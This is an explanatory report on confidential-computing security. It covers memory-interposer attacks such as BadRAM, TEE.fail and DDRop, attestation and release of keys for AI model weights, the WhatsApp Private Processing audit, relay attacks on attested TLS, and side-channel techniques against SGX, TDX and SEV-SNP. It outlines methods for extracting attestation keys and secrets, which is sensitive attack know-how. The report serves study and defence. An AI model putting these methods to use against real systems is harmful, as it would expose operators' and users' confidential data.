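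*When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on the BadRAM attack, concludes that large-memory designs with weaker encryption depend on strong access control. A fault in the access checks, once a limited problem, now exposes ciphertext that an attacker can copy and replay.

### False addresses: BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, which researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham disclosed in December 2024, defeats the access checks by creating an alias. The University of Birmingham's *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes* explains that every memory module has an SPD chip, which reports the module's size, speed and configuration to the processor at start-up. The researchers changed the stored size. If a module reports twice the memory it has, the processor uses twice as many addresses, and two addresses refer to each physical location.

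SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table protects a guest's page only under its proper address. Under the false address, the page looks like ordinary memory, so the hypervisor can read and write it. The hypervisor sees only ciphertext, but it can save a copy and put it back later. It can do the same to the encrypted records that AMD's firmware keeps about each guest, including the launch measurement. The researchers, quoted in ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, said they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any SEV-protected VM with less than $10 of equipment.

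BadRAM usually requires physical access to the SPD chip. However, Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) reports that some manufacturers leave the chip unlocked, in some cases to support coloured lighting on gaming memory. An attacker who has root access or has compromised the BIOS, the firmware that sets up memory at start-up, could then carry out the attack in software, without physical access.

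AMD responded by adding a check for aliases at start-up, much like the one Intel had built when it gave up the counter tree. Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven and Birmingham, shows how an attacker can evade a check that runs only at start-up. The researchers spent less than 50 euros building an interposer for DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. The interposer passes signals through unchanged while the machine starts, so the check finds no alias. Later, on command, it redirects some signals to create one.

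On Intel machines, Battering RAM gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, as Intel acknowledges. Johnson and colleagues had explained in 2021 that all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, and that a malicious enclave could use an alias inside the protected region to access any other enclave's memory. Battering RAM creates such an alias. When the attacker's enclave reads through it, the processor decrypts the victim's data as if it belonged to the attacker.

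SEV-SNP gives each guest its own encryption key, so an attacker who reads memory through an alias gets ciphertext. The attacker can still replay old ciphertext, and the attack bypasses the BadRAM fix. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and that software can't easily repair the flaw, because it lies in the hardware's design.

### Listening to the bus: WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap at about the same time. Its interposer records DDR4 traffic without altering anything in memory, and the attacker looks for repeated ciphertext. The researchers used second-hand electronics and slowed the bus so that their old equipment could keep up. According to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, they took control of an enclave's execution and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

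Among Intel processors, WireTap and Battering RAM were demonstrated only on third-generation Xeons, which use DDR4 memory. Less than a month later, on 28 October 2025, five of the WireTap researchers and a new colleague announced TEE.fail, the same kind of attack on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected.

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument for recording digital signals. The attacker also needs root control of the host. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, and the interposer captures only one of a module's two channels, so the researchers used the kernel to place the relevant pages in memory that the interposer could observe.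 Since the kernel controls when an enclave runs, they could also match each step of its execution to the recorded traffic.

They aimed at the Provisioning Certification Enclave, an Intel-signed enclave that holds the key a machine uses to vouch for its other attestation keys. SGX and TDX both depend on it. The enclave makes signatures with elliptic-curve cryptography, and for each one it picks a secret number *k* that it never uses again. In the usual scheme, one half of the signature is:

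s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Everything in the equation is public except *k* and the private key *d*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate *d*.

To use *k*, the enclave fills a small table with precomputed values, then works through *k* a few bits at a time and takes the matching entry at each step. If it took four bits at a time, for example, the table would have 16 entries. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table and used it to recognise which entry the enclave took at each step. The sequence of entries let them recover *k* from a single signing operation.

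The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate", the best status available. With the machine's key, the researchers could sign false SGX and TDX reports for software running with no protection. This also let them defeat NVIDIA's GPU protections in applications that relied on those reports.

Applications hold secrets that can also be stolen, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclave would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts inside SGX and had a market value of $57 million. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key. Without forging an attestation, the researchers read a private key directly from the Secret enclave on one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. On AMD's Zen 5 processors,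 with ciphertext hiding available, they extracted signing keys from constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential VM.

### Dropped writes: DDRop

TEE.fail could read secrets on DDR5 but could not change memory. DDR5's different command format makes the address tricks used in Battering RAM impractical. In its October 2025 notice, Intel thanked the security company Fortanix for describing an attack that would need an interposer able to replay data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) demonstrated such an attack by making the memory module ignore some of the processor's writes.

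When a DDR5 module receives a damaged command, it discards the command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer deliberately damages a chosen write command and blocks the alert, so the old data stays in memory and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, not counting labour or development. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the device runs at DDR5's normal speed, so it can't be detected by a slowdown. It takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, but doesn't need physical access again after installation.

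DDRop works against TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP. All three lack freshness protection, so old data still decrypts without an error. The attack went furthest on TDX, where the TDX module encrypts the page tables for private memory with the guest's key.

The attack begins with a confidential VM that the attacker owns:

1. The attacker arranges for a physical page to hold data that would make sense as page-table entries, encrypted under that VM's key.
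2. The hypervisor gives the page to the TDX module as a new page table, which it is allowed to do.
3. The module writes empty entries to the page to clear it, and the interposer drops those writes.
4. The module now relies on a table full of the attacker's entries, which can point to any physical address in the machine.

According to the researchers, this step works every time. It lets the attacker's VM bypass every ownership check described for TDX, because the processor relies on the tables being correct. It doesn't require a bug in the victim.

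### What cryptographic integrity changes

The consequences depend on which of two integrity modes the machine uses. The default, logical integrity, relies on the ownership bit stored with each block. The bit exposes tampering by the hypervisor but not by another TDX guest, because that guest's writes also count as TDX writes.

A rogue guest can therefore overwrite another guest's memory and control records, but without the victim's key, whatever it writes decrypts to random data. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this random data to switch on the setting that lets the hypervisor debug a guest. The setting is a single bit, which random data has an even chance of switching on, so an attacker needs two attempts on average. With debugging on, the hypervisor can request the victim's memory from the module in readable form. The attacker then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps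 running with its attestation status unchanged.

Cryptographic integrity stores a check value with each block. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. If a rogue guest writes to a victim's block under the wrong key, the check fails the next time the block is read with the victim's key, which stops the debugging attack. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the researchers demonstrated both that attack and the one that reads a victim's memory only in the default mode. Intel also recommends cryptographic integrity against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM.

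But the check value does not include a counter. When the interposer drops a write, the old data and old check value remain in memory and still match. The attacker can therefore take over the page tables of their own VM in either mode and change anything encrypted under that VM's key, including the launch measurement. The researchers started a VM with a backdoor and replaced its measurement with a legitimate VM's. The module then produced a valid attestation report containing the false measurement.

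So cryptographic integrity protects a running VM from this attack, but not a customer who is about to start a new VM. The customer may send passwords or data to the attacker's VM, believing it is their own. For many services this is as bad as the attacker reading the real VM's memory, since a new VM typically receives its secrets only after attestation.

### Whether physical attacks count

The table leaves out control of the host's software, which every attack in it requires.

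| Attack | Further access | Cost of parts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext side channels on SEV | None | None | Keys from constant-time code |
| BadRAM | SPD chip; none if it is unlocked | About $10 | Forged SEV-SNP attestation, backdoored guests |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer | Under €50 | Reading and writing SGX memory; replay on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 interposer | Second-hand electronics | SGX attestation key |
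| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer | Under $1,000 | Attestation key for SGX and TDX; keys from SEV-SNP guests |
| DDRop | DDR5 interposer | $159 | Forged TDX attestation; victim's memory in default mode |

Intel and AMD both regard interposers as out of scope, and Intel has declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for the DDR4 attacks. Their documentation supports this position. Both companies published these limits years before anyone built the devices, so customers who read them had fair warning.

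Vendors sometimes address physical attacks that they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different physical attack that could let an intruder run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too and describes the updates as defence in depth. AMD also fixed BadRAM through firmware. Intel, however, has told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in its existing processors. Whether a vendor addresses an attack therefore seems to depend at least partly on whether a fix is possible.

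*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues object that many applications adopt server TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, even though these TEEs still rely on the operator for physical security. Some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, even one in the home of an operator who could profit from cheating. BuilderNet, one of the systems the team broke, handles millions of dollars of Ethereum transactions a month, and a dishonest operator could have used the attack to trade ahead of its users without detection. Projects like these had often dismissed physical attacks as requiring a laboratory and expensive equipment, but the equipment is now too cheap for that argument to hold.

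A large cloud company is better protected by guards, cameras and staff who would lose their jobs if caught. DDRop still weakens the argument that remote administrators and people with physical access to the servers are usually different people, because the device can be installed in one visit and someone else can then run the attack remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a contractor could install it, someone could fit it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel access.

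Good physical security at the customer's provider also does not protect against a stolen attestation key. A key taken from one machine can sign false reports for software running on any other, so an attacker can buy a server, extract its key in private and use it to impersonate a machine in a guarded data centre. Some blockchain projects have responded by checking a machine's location or accepting only processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future, and say that scaling memory encryption without giving up the old guarantees is an open research problem.

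## Remote attestation and the release of secrets

A stolen attestation key is dangerous because customers rely on signed reports to decide whether to trust a machine with their secrets. Since the host can read a TEE's initial image, customers send passwords, keys and data only after checking the report.

### From launch to signed report

On SEV-SNP, the host passes the guest's initial image to the AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor that runs AMD's firmware. The secure processor hashes each page's contents along with details such as its address, and combines the results into one value, the measurement. Changing a single byte of the image changes the measurement. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a system that runs AI features inside SEV-SNP guests, calls this value the launch digest.

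The initial image is often just boot firmware, a kernel and a few start-up programs. This measured code has to check whatever it loads afterwards, for example by comparing the disk's contents with a hash stored in the image. Otherwise, the measurement doesn't cover what it loads.

A running guest can request a report from the secure processor. The report contains the measurement, the guest's launch settings, the firmware's version numbers, an identifier for the chip and 64 bytes that the guest supplies. The secure processor signs those 64 bytes without interpreting them. Guests use them to tie the report to one exchange, by including a public key or a nonce (a random number that the other party has just generated).

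The secure processor signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which is specific to the chip and its firmware version. AMD's online key service supplies a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate, so a verifier only needs to know the root key in advance. Intel's chain is similar, with its attestation enclave in place of the secure processor.

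A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report. The verifier also needs a policy that lists the measurements, settings and firmware versions it will accept.

### Releasing the key to a model's weights

Suppose a company wants to run an AI model on rented servers without letting the cloud provider copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The company encrypts the weights and stores them on the provider's disks. It can't leave the decryption key in the VM image, which the provider can read. It also can't rely on the VM's memory to keep the key, because the processor encrypts that memory with a temporary key and machines restart often, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. The company therefore keeps the decryption key on its own key server.

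1. The company builds a VM image containing the program that runs the model, and calculates the measurement that the image should produce.
2. The provider starts the image. The program creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, in protected memory and contacts the key server.
3. The key server sends a nonce.
4. The program hashes the nonce together with its public key, puts the hash in the 64-byte field and requests a report.
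5. The program sends the report, its public key and the chip's certificate to the key server, which makes the checks in the table below.
6. If every check succeeds, the key server encrypts the weights key with the program's public key and sends it. The provider can't decrypt this message because the private key never leaves protected memory.
7. The program recovers the weights key and uses it to decrypt the weights inside protected memory.

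| The key server checks that | Without this check, the provider could |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to AMD's root key | Sign a false report with a key of its own |
| The signature matches the report | Edit the measurement in a genuine report |
| The measurement has the expected value | Add code to the image that copies the weights |
| The launch settings forbid debugging | Start the correct image in debug mode and read its memory |
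| The firmware versions in the certificate are recent enough | Run old firmware with a known flaw |
| The hash includes the nonce | Reuse an old report from a guest that it has since broken into |
| The hash includes the public key | Substitute its own public key and decrypt the reply |
| The chip is on an approved list | Use an attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere |

If the model runs on a GPU, the company needs a second attestation report, this one from the GPU. The company can't take the key back once the server has sent it. If a visitor to the service later finds a bug that exposes the program's memory, the visitor can copy the weights even though every check was correct.

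### Mistakes in a real system

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses the same kind of attestation to protect messages while an AI model summarises them. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail, each of which could have let an attacker bypass the client's attestation check.

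Two of the problems involved data that the measurement did not cover. The guest read its environment variables after the hardware had measured it, so an insider at Meta could have used one to load code that recorded every message. The guest also accepted unmeasured tables that the hypervisor supplied to describe the machine's hardware. A false table could have introduced a fake device with access to the guest's private memory.

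The third mistake was that WhatsApp's client read the firmware version from the body of the report instead of from AMD's certificate. Compromised firmware can write any version number into a report, but it can't forge AMD's signature on a certificate for a newer version.

Lastly, the reports contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one guest could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely.

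Meta fixed all four before launch. Across the whole audit, it fixed 16 issues fully and four partly, and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits regards the problems as gaps in implementation, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other deployments to have the same problems.

### One key for each firmware version

The firmware check works only if old firmware can't sign reports as newer firmware. AMD's earlier designs, SEV and SEV-ES, did not ensure this. Each chip signed its reports with one permanent key, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. An attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, extract the key and forge reports for any version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same.

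SEV-SNP makes the key depend on the version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works on AMD's "Milan" server processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed, *R*, stored in fuses, tiny components that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. When the machine starts, permanent code called the boot ROM checks the version of the firmware it is about to load, a number from 0 to 255, and hashes the seed repeatedly:

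S(255) = R

S(v) = H(S(v + 1))

so that S(v) = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(R)

H is a one-way hash function, and the exponent gives the number of times the boot ROM applies it. For version 7 the boot ROM hashes the root seed 248 times, and for version 8 it does so 247 times. It then prepares a seed for the firmware, where ‖ means joining two values:

seed(v) = H(00000000 ‖ S(v))

Firmware at version 8 receives seed(8) and S(7). It can use S(7) to compute the seeds for version 7 and all earlier versions. AMD allows this so that an updated machine can still produce reports for an earlier version.

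Firmware at version 7 receives only seed(7) and S(6). To calculate seed(8) it would need S(8), and the only way to get from S(6) to S(8) is to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. The boot ROM erases the values for newer versions and locks the root seed before the firmware starts. An attacker who takes over version 7 can therefore sign reports only as version 7 or older, and a customer who requires version 8 will reject them.

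The chip repeats this calculation for three layers of updatable code: the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. The seed from one layer replaces *R* in the next layer's calculation, and the zeros keep each layer's seed separate from its chain of versions. The chip derives the VCEK from the last seed, so an update to any layer produces a new key, for which AMD issues a new certificate.

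### Extracting the root seed

The scheme fails if an attacker learns *R*. Earlier researchers had already extracted seeds from AMD chips by disturbing their power supply, but they had to open the case. In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported extracting a seed from a Milan processor, the EPYC 7413, with software alone. Their attacker needs root control of the host and must be able to rewrite the flash memory that stores the firmware, which an administrator can do through the server's remote management controller.

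The first stage, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw in how the boot ROM decrypts firmware to run the attacker's code on the secure processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details and released new firmware. But nobody can change the boot ROM after manufacture, and it doesn't prevent an attacker from reinstalling old firmware. The versioned keys should make this harmless, since old firmware can obtain only old keys.

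The second stage, BadFuse, gets around that protection. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. An attacker can find a fuse's value by trying to set it to 1 and checking whether the chip's attestation key changes, which happens only if the fuse was 0. The attacker can recover the whole seed this way, or use the fuses to make the chip accept malicious firmware with a high version number. Either method lets the attacker forge a valid report for any firmware version and any guest.

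AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onward. The notice doesn't mention BadFuse. In April, AMD had told the researchers that an internal expert saw no need to act on BadFuse because it depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

This answer isn't reasonable because SEV-SNP assumes that customers don't trust the host to keep its firmware up to date. A malicious host can install the old firmware, extract the seed and forge reports showing the latest version. AMD designed versioned keys to defeat this kind of rollback. Requiring recent firmware therefore doesn't protect a customer on these chips, and the safest policy is to reject Milan processors entirely. A verifier can do so because AMD uses a different root certificate for each generation of server processor.

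Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations. They recommend write-protecting the fuses and deriving keys from the firmware's actual contents, but most of their proposals would require new chips.

A cloud provider needs to extract the secrets of only one machine to use such an attack. As deeglaze points out in *Move fast, make shit*, the provider decides where each job runs, so it can send a chosen customer's jobs to that machine.

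### SGX.Fail and slow revocation

Even when versioned keys work, someone has to decide when an old version is no longer acceptable. For SGX, Intel makes much of this decision through its attestation service, which rates each machine's status. After researchers disclose a flaw, Intel supplies new microcode to computer makers, who include it in their own updates, which each machine's owner must then install. Intel gives makers and owners time to do this before it lowers the ratings of unpatched machines, so a machine with a publicly known flaw can still receive a good rating in the meantime.

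*SGX.Fail* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2024) examined how these delays affected two products: Secret, the blockchain that the TEE.fail researchers later attacked through the memory bus, and PowerDVD, which uses SGX to protect the keys for Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Neither vendor could meet its original security goals, and the researchers thought this was likely due to SGX's long update timelines and manual update process. A vendor that accepts machines that aren't fully updated lets attackers in, but one that rejects them may lock out customers whose computer maker never released an update.

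Attestation can therefore confirm that a machine has a particular update, as long as the signing key is still secret, but it can't confirm that the machine has no known flaws. Some flaws, including the one that TEE.fail exploited, have no update to check for. And when AMD repaired a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, some platforms needed a separate firmware update before a guest could confirm the repair through its attestation report.

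### Diverted connections

The key server in the weights example only had to send one message. Most services need a continuing connection, and developers often create one by adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. In attested TLS, the server also provides an attestation report.

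Sardar, Moustafa and Aura found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard send the attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client can verify that it has reached a genuine TEE running the right code, but not whose TEE it is. An attacker on the network can therefore divert the connection to a different machine that passes the same check, perhaps one the attacker can open up and probe.

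In a related attack, called a relay, the client connects to the attacker instead of the intended TEE. The attacker obtains a fresh report from that TEE and forwards it to the client. If nothing ties the report to the client's connection, the client accepts it and encrypts its data with keys that the attacker knows.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection during the handshake. A report can be tied to the first shared secret, to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, or to the keys that encrypt the application's data. Only the last ensures that the client sends its data to the machine that produced the report. The results below come from Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake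 Attestation Considered Harmful*.

| Included in the report | Used in | Ties the report to |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing | None of the three |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | None of the three |
| Value derived from the start of the handshake | – | First shared secret |
| Server's public key | – | None of the three |
| Attestation nonce and handshake value | – | First shared secret |
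| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry consortium's prototype | None of the three |
| Attestation nonce, public key and handshake value | A draft internet standard | First shared secret |

All seven methods allowed relay attacks, but some are much harder than others. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker just forwards it to the real TEE. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists this requirement for attacks on Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform whose versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are affected on both SEV-SNP and TDX. An attacker who can steal that key may be able to steal other data from the TEE too. But the key can also be used elsewhere after the break-in, so one brief leak can expose later connections.

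After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta added the client's TLS nonce to each report. This prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but in a relay attack, the attacker obtains a new one. Trail of Bits had recommended using a value derived from the record of the handshake, as in a draft standard for attestation after the handshake.

The makers of the affected software responded in different ways. Cocos AI published a security advisory in March 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype, and the draft standard was withdrawn. In September, Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. The same month, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reported that Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast remained vulnerable, and listed Meta's updated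 design as using an attestation nonce and a public key. A later notice, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), limits the Contrast flaw it covers to those earlier versions.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from a vendor of confidential computing software, accepts the research but objects to headlines saying that confidential computing's "core trust mechanism is broken". It argues that the researchers broke a type of protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation. This seems right for relay attacks. Sardar and colleagues believe that attestation after the handshake can tie the report to the keys for application data, because those keys exist by then. Diversion is a different problem, because even a report tied perfectly to a connection doesn't identify who owns the machine at the other end.

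### Public logs and reproducible builds

Attestation also can't show that the measured code is safe. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware will accurately report the measurement of an image with a backdoor, because a measurement identifies software without describing its behaviour.

In the weights example, the company knew what the program's measurement should be because it wrote the program. A WhatsApp user doesn't know the right measurement, so the user's phone needs a list of approved ones. If Meta could change that list secretly, it could approve a version of its software that copies messages.

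A transparency log makes the list public. WhatsApp's client accepts only software whose measurements appear in a log run by another company, currently Cloudflare. Apple takes a similar approach with Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on servers. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that Apple logs every production build and that users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log. A company can still publish malicious software in the log, but doing so leaves evidence that outsiders can find, and the company can't secretly give one user a special version.

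Outsiders still need a way to connect a measurement to source code they can read. Reproducible builds provide this, because anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file and can check that its measurement matches the log. Such builds are hard to achieve because build tools often insert details such as the current time. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), the full audit report, found that outsiders could not reproduce WhatsApp's VM images. In April 2026, Trail of Bits said that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

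The audit also found that log entries never expired, so clients could have kept accepting an old version after someone discovered a serious bug in it. The October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper describes expiry dates and a way to revoke entries. Guests enforce these using the processor's protected clock, which they set from authenticated time servers so that the host can't make an expired version look current.

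### Tying a chip to a data centre

An attestation report identifies the chip but not its location. Someone has to establish separately which building the chip is in, or at least which company owns it. The WhatsApp audit found that clients did not check whether a chip belonged to Meta, so they would have accepted a report signed with a key taken from any genuine AMD server, including one in an attacker's home. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an external log.

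The blockchain projects that responded to TEE.fail with location checks and lists of approved processors are doing much the same. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way for an organisation to vouch for its own machines. The paper argues that this would also deal with diversion, because an attacker could divert a connection only to another of the organisation's machines, where physical attacks should not be feasible.

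These schemes work best against an outsider who has bought a server and extracted its key. They offer much less protection against the organisation that vouches for the machines, because its staff could attack one without moving it. Approving a server's location also doesn't fix weaknesses in its chip. A remote intruder who takes control of an approved Milan server can extract its root seed without entering the building, then forge reports that carry the approved server's identifier.

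## Side channels: what leaks through shared processor hardware

A TEE that passes every attestation check still shares caches, timers and a power supply with its host. *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX Applications* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025) points out that SGX protects the contents of memory but does not hide which locations a program uses. If those locations depend on a secret, an attacker who watches them can often work out the secret.

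### Why the host gets cleaner measurements

Side channels are older than TEEs. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers had described a well-known cache attack eight years before Intel made SGX public. An attacker without special privileges gets very noisy measurements and often has to average over many runs, because other programs use the same cache, the operating system moves the victim from core to core, and the targeted computation may last a few microseconds.

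The host can remove most of this noise. It decides which core the victim runs on, what else runs there and how fast the core runs. In their TDX experiments, Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (*TDXdown*, 2024) switched off the prefetchers, which load data into the cache before a program requests it and would have made the results noisier. They also manually set the processor's frequency. A host can also turn off caching on the victim's core.

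None of this breaks the TEE's access rules. According to Wilke, most of the extra side channels arise because the host still has to manage timers and allocate memory.

### Reading a key from page faults

SGX rejects false page-table entries, but the kernel can still mark any of an enclave's pages as absent, because it sometimes needs to move pages to disk. When the enclave accesses an absent page, the processor stops the enclave and reports a page fault to the kernel, identifying the page. In a controlled-channel attack, the kernel marks pages as absent on purpose to learn which pages the enclave uses and in what order.

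Suppose an enclave decrypts messages with older RSA code that works through the secret key bit by bit. For every bit it squares a number, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies the result by another number. The squaring function is on page S, the multiplying function is on page M, and the loop that calls them is on a third page. The kernel keeps only one of the three pages available at a time, so every call causes a fault.

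| Key bit | Functions the enclave calls | Faults on S and M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Square, multiply | S M |
| 0 | Square | S |
| 1 | Square, multiply | S M |
| 1 | Square, multiply | S M |

The kernel observes the sequence S M S S M S M. Each S starts a new bit, and an M after it means that the bit is 1, so the key begins 1011. This takes only one decryption and requires no timing measurements or statistics.

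Cryptographic keys are the usual target, but Wilke notes that the first paper on the attack also recovered information from ordinary software, such as image decoders.

On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor can cause faults in the same way through the second step of address translation. On TDX, it has to use the TDX module to block a guest's page temporarily, and can then observe the resulting fault. Wilke and colleagues found this slightly less flexible than on SGX or SEV, since the hypervisor can't block only writes or only execution.

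*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain company Flashbots, proposes removing the blocking function or limiting it to shared pages. It also suggests fixing each guest's maximum memory in advance, so that the hypervisor never has to move pages to make room. TDX does not guarantee that a guest will keep running, so Intel could let one guest keep its memory even if others slow down. The function probably exists so that cloud companies can reclaim memory from idle customers, which they would no longer be able to do.

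### Table lookups and the cache

Page faults show which 4-kilobyte page a program accessed. Caches work in 64-byte blocks called lines, so a cache attack can locate an access much more precisely.

The standard example is AES software that looks up precomputed values in a table. A common version has tables of 256 entries with 4 bytes each, so each table fills 16 cache lines with 16 entries per line. In the first round of encryption, the program calculates the position of each entry as

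i = p ⊕ k

where p is a byte of the message and k is a byte of the key. If the attacker learns which of the 16 lines the program read, they know the top four bits of i. If they also know the message, they can calculate the top four bits of k. Repeating this for every key byte gives half the key, and the later rounds give enough information to find the rest.

An attacker can find out which cache line the victim program used by filling part of the cache with their own data, letting it run, and then timing how long their data takes to reload. A slow reload means the victim's data pushed the attacker's out.

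TDX guests are exposed to a more direct method. TDX encrypts each guest's memory with its own key, and the key's number forms part of the address that the cache uses. If the host reads a line of a guest's memory under a different key number, the processor removes the guest's copy of the line from the cache, though the host doesn't get the contents. The host can later time another read. If the guest has used the line in the meantime, the processor removes it again. Wilke and colleagues measured 600 to 1,000 processor cycles for such a read, longer than an ordinary read from DRAM.

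In *TDXploit*, a paper from August 2025, Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues found that the host can also spy on a guest by timing the instruction that flushes a line from the cache, which takes a different amount of time if the line was there. On other systems this attack works only on memory that the attacker and the victim share, but on TDX it works anywhere in a guest's memory. The researchers recovered a complete key from table-based AES after watching 8,986 encryptions. A careful program would avoid this particular attack by using the processor's AES instructions, which need no table, but databases and image decoders also look things up by secret values and have no such instruction.

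### One instruction at a time

In the RSA example, a developer might put the loop and both functions on the same page. Calls between them would then cause no page faults, whatever the key. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a leak that would remain, a branch that executes five instructions if a secret bit is 1 and two if it is 0. Resuming an enclave can take up to a thousand cycles, so the difference is far too small to detect by ordinary timing, but an attacker who can count instructions will see it.

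SGX-Step, a free research tool, lets the kernel interrupt an enclave after each instruction. The kernel sets the processor's timer so that an interrupt arrives just after the enclave resumes. It also clears the accessed bit in the page table, which records whether the enclave has used the page. The processor has to set this bit again when it runs the enclave's next instruction, which slows the instruction and makes it easier to time the interrupt to arrive while it runs. If the bit is still clear afterwards, the interrupt came too early and the kernel doesn't count it as a step.

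Constable and colleagues report that in the tool's original tests, over 97 percent of interrupts landed on the first instruction and the rest came too early. By discarding the early ones, the attacker can count exactly how many instructions the enclave has executed.

One team used the tool to count the steps that Intel's own SGX software took to find the length of a string, and recovered a full AES key from the counts. Others identified the version of the software in an enclave from the number of instructions between page accesses. The processor finishes its current instruction before responding to an interrupt, so the delay can reveal which instruction it was running and sometimes the values that instruction was working on.

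An attacker can also keep the enclave from advancing by making the same instruction fault repeatedly. This technique, called "zero-stepping", lets the attacker measure that instruction as many times as they like, even if the program runs only once.

Wilke showed that single-stepping also works on SEV-SNP confidential VMs and released a tool for it, SEV-Step. A VM is harder to single-step than an enclave because it runs a whole operating system that handles interrupts itself, but the basic method, a carefully set timer, is the same.

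### Two attempts to stop single-stepping

Intel knew about these attacks when it designed TDX, and it built a countermeasure into the TDX module. On every interrupt, before returning control to the hypervisor, the module checks whether the guest has moved forward by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, or whether at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's clock have passed since the guest started running. If either is true, it treats the interrupt as normal. Otherwise, it treats the interrupt as a possible attack and runs the guest for a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before handing over control.

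Wilke and colleagues got around the time check by slowing the processor down. The clock ticks at a constant rate whatever the core's speed. On their test machine, they reduced the core from its normal 2,800 megahertz to 800. Entering the guest, executing one instruction and leaving again then took more than 4,096 ticks, so the module detected nothing wrong. They ran 1.26 million instructions this way without a counting error.

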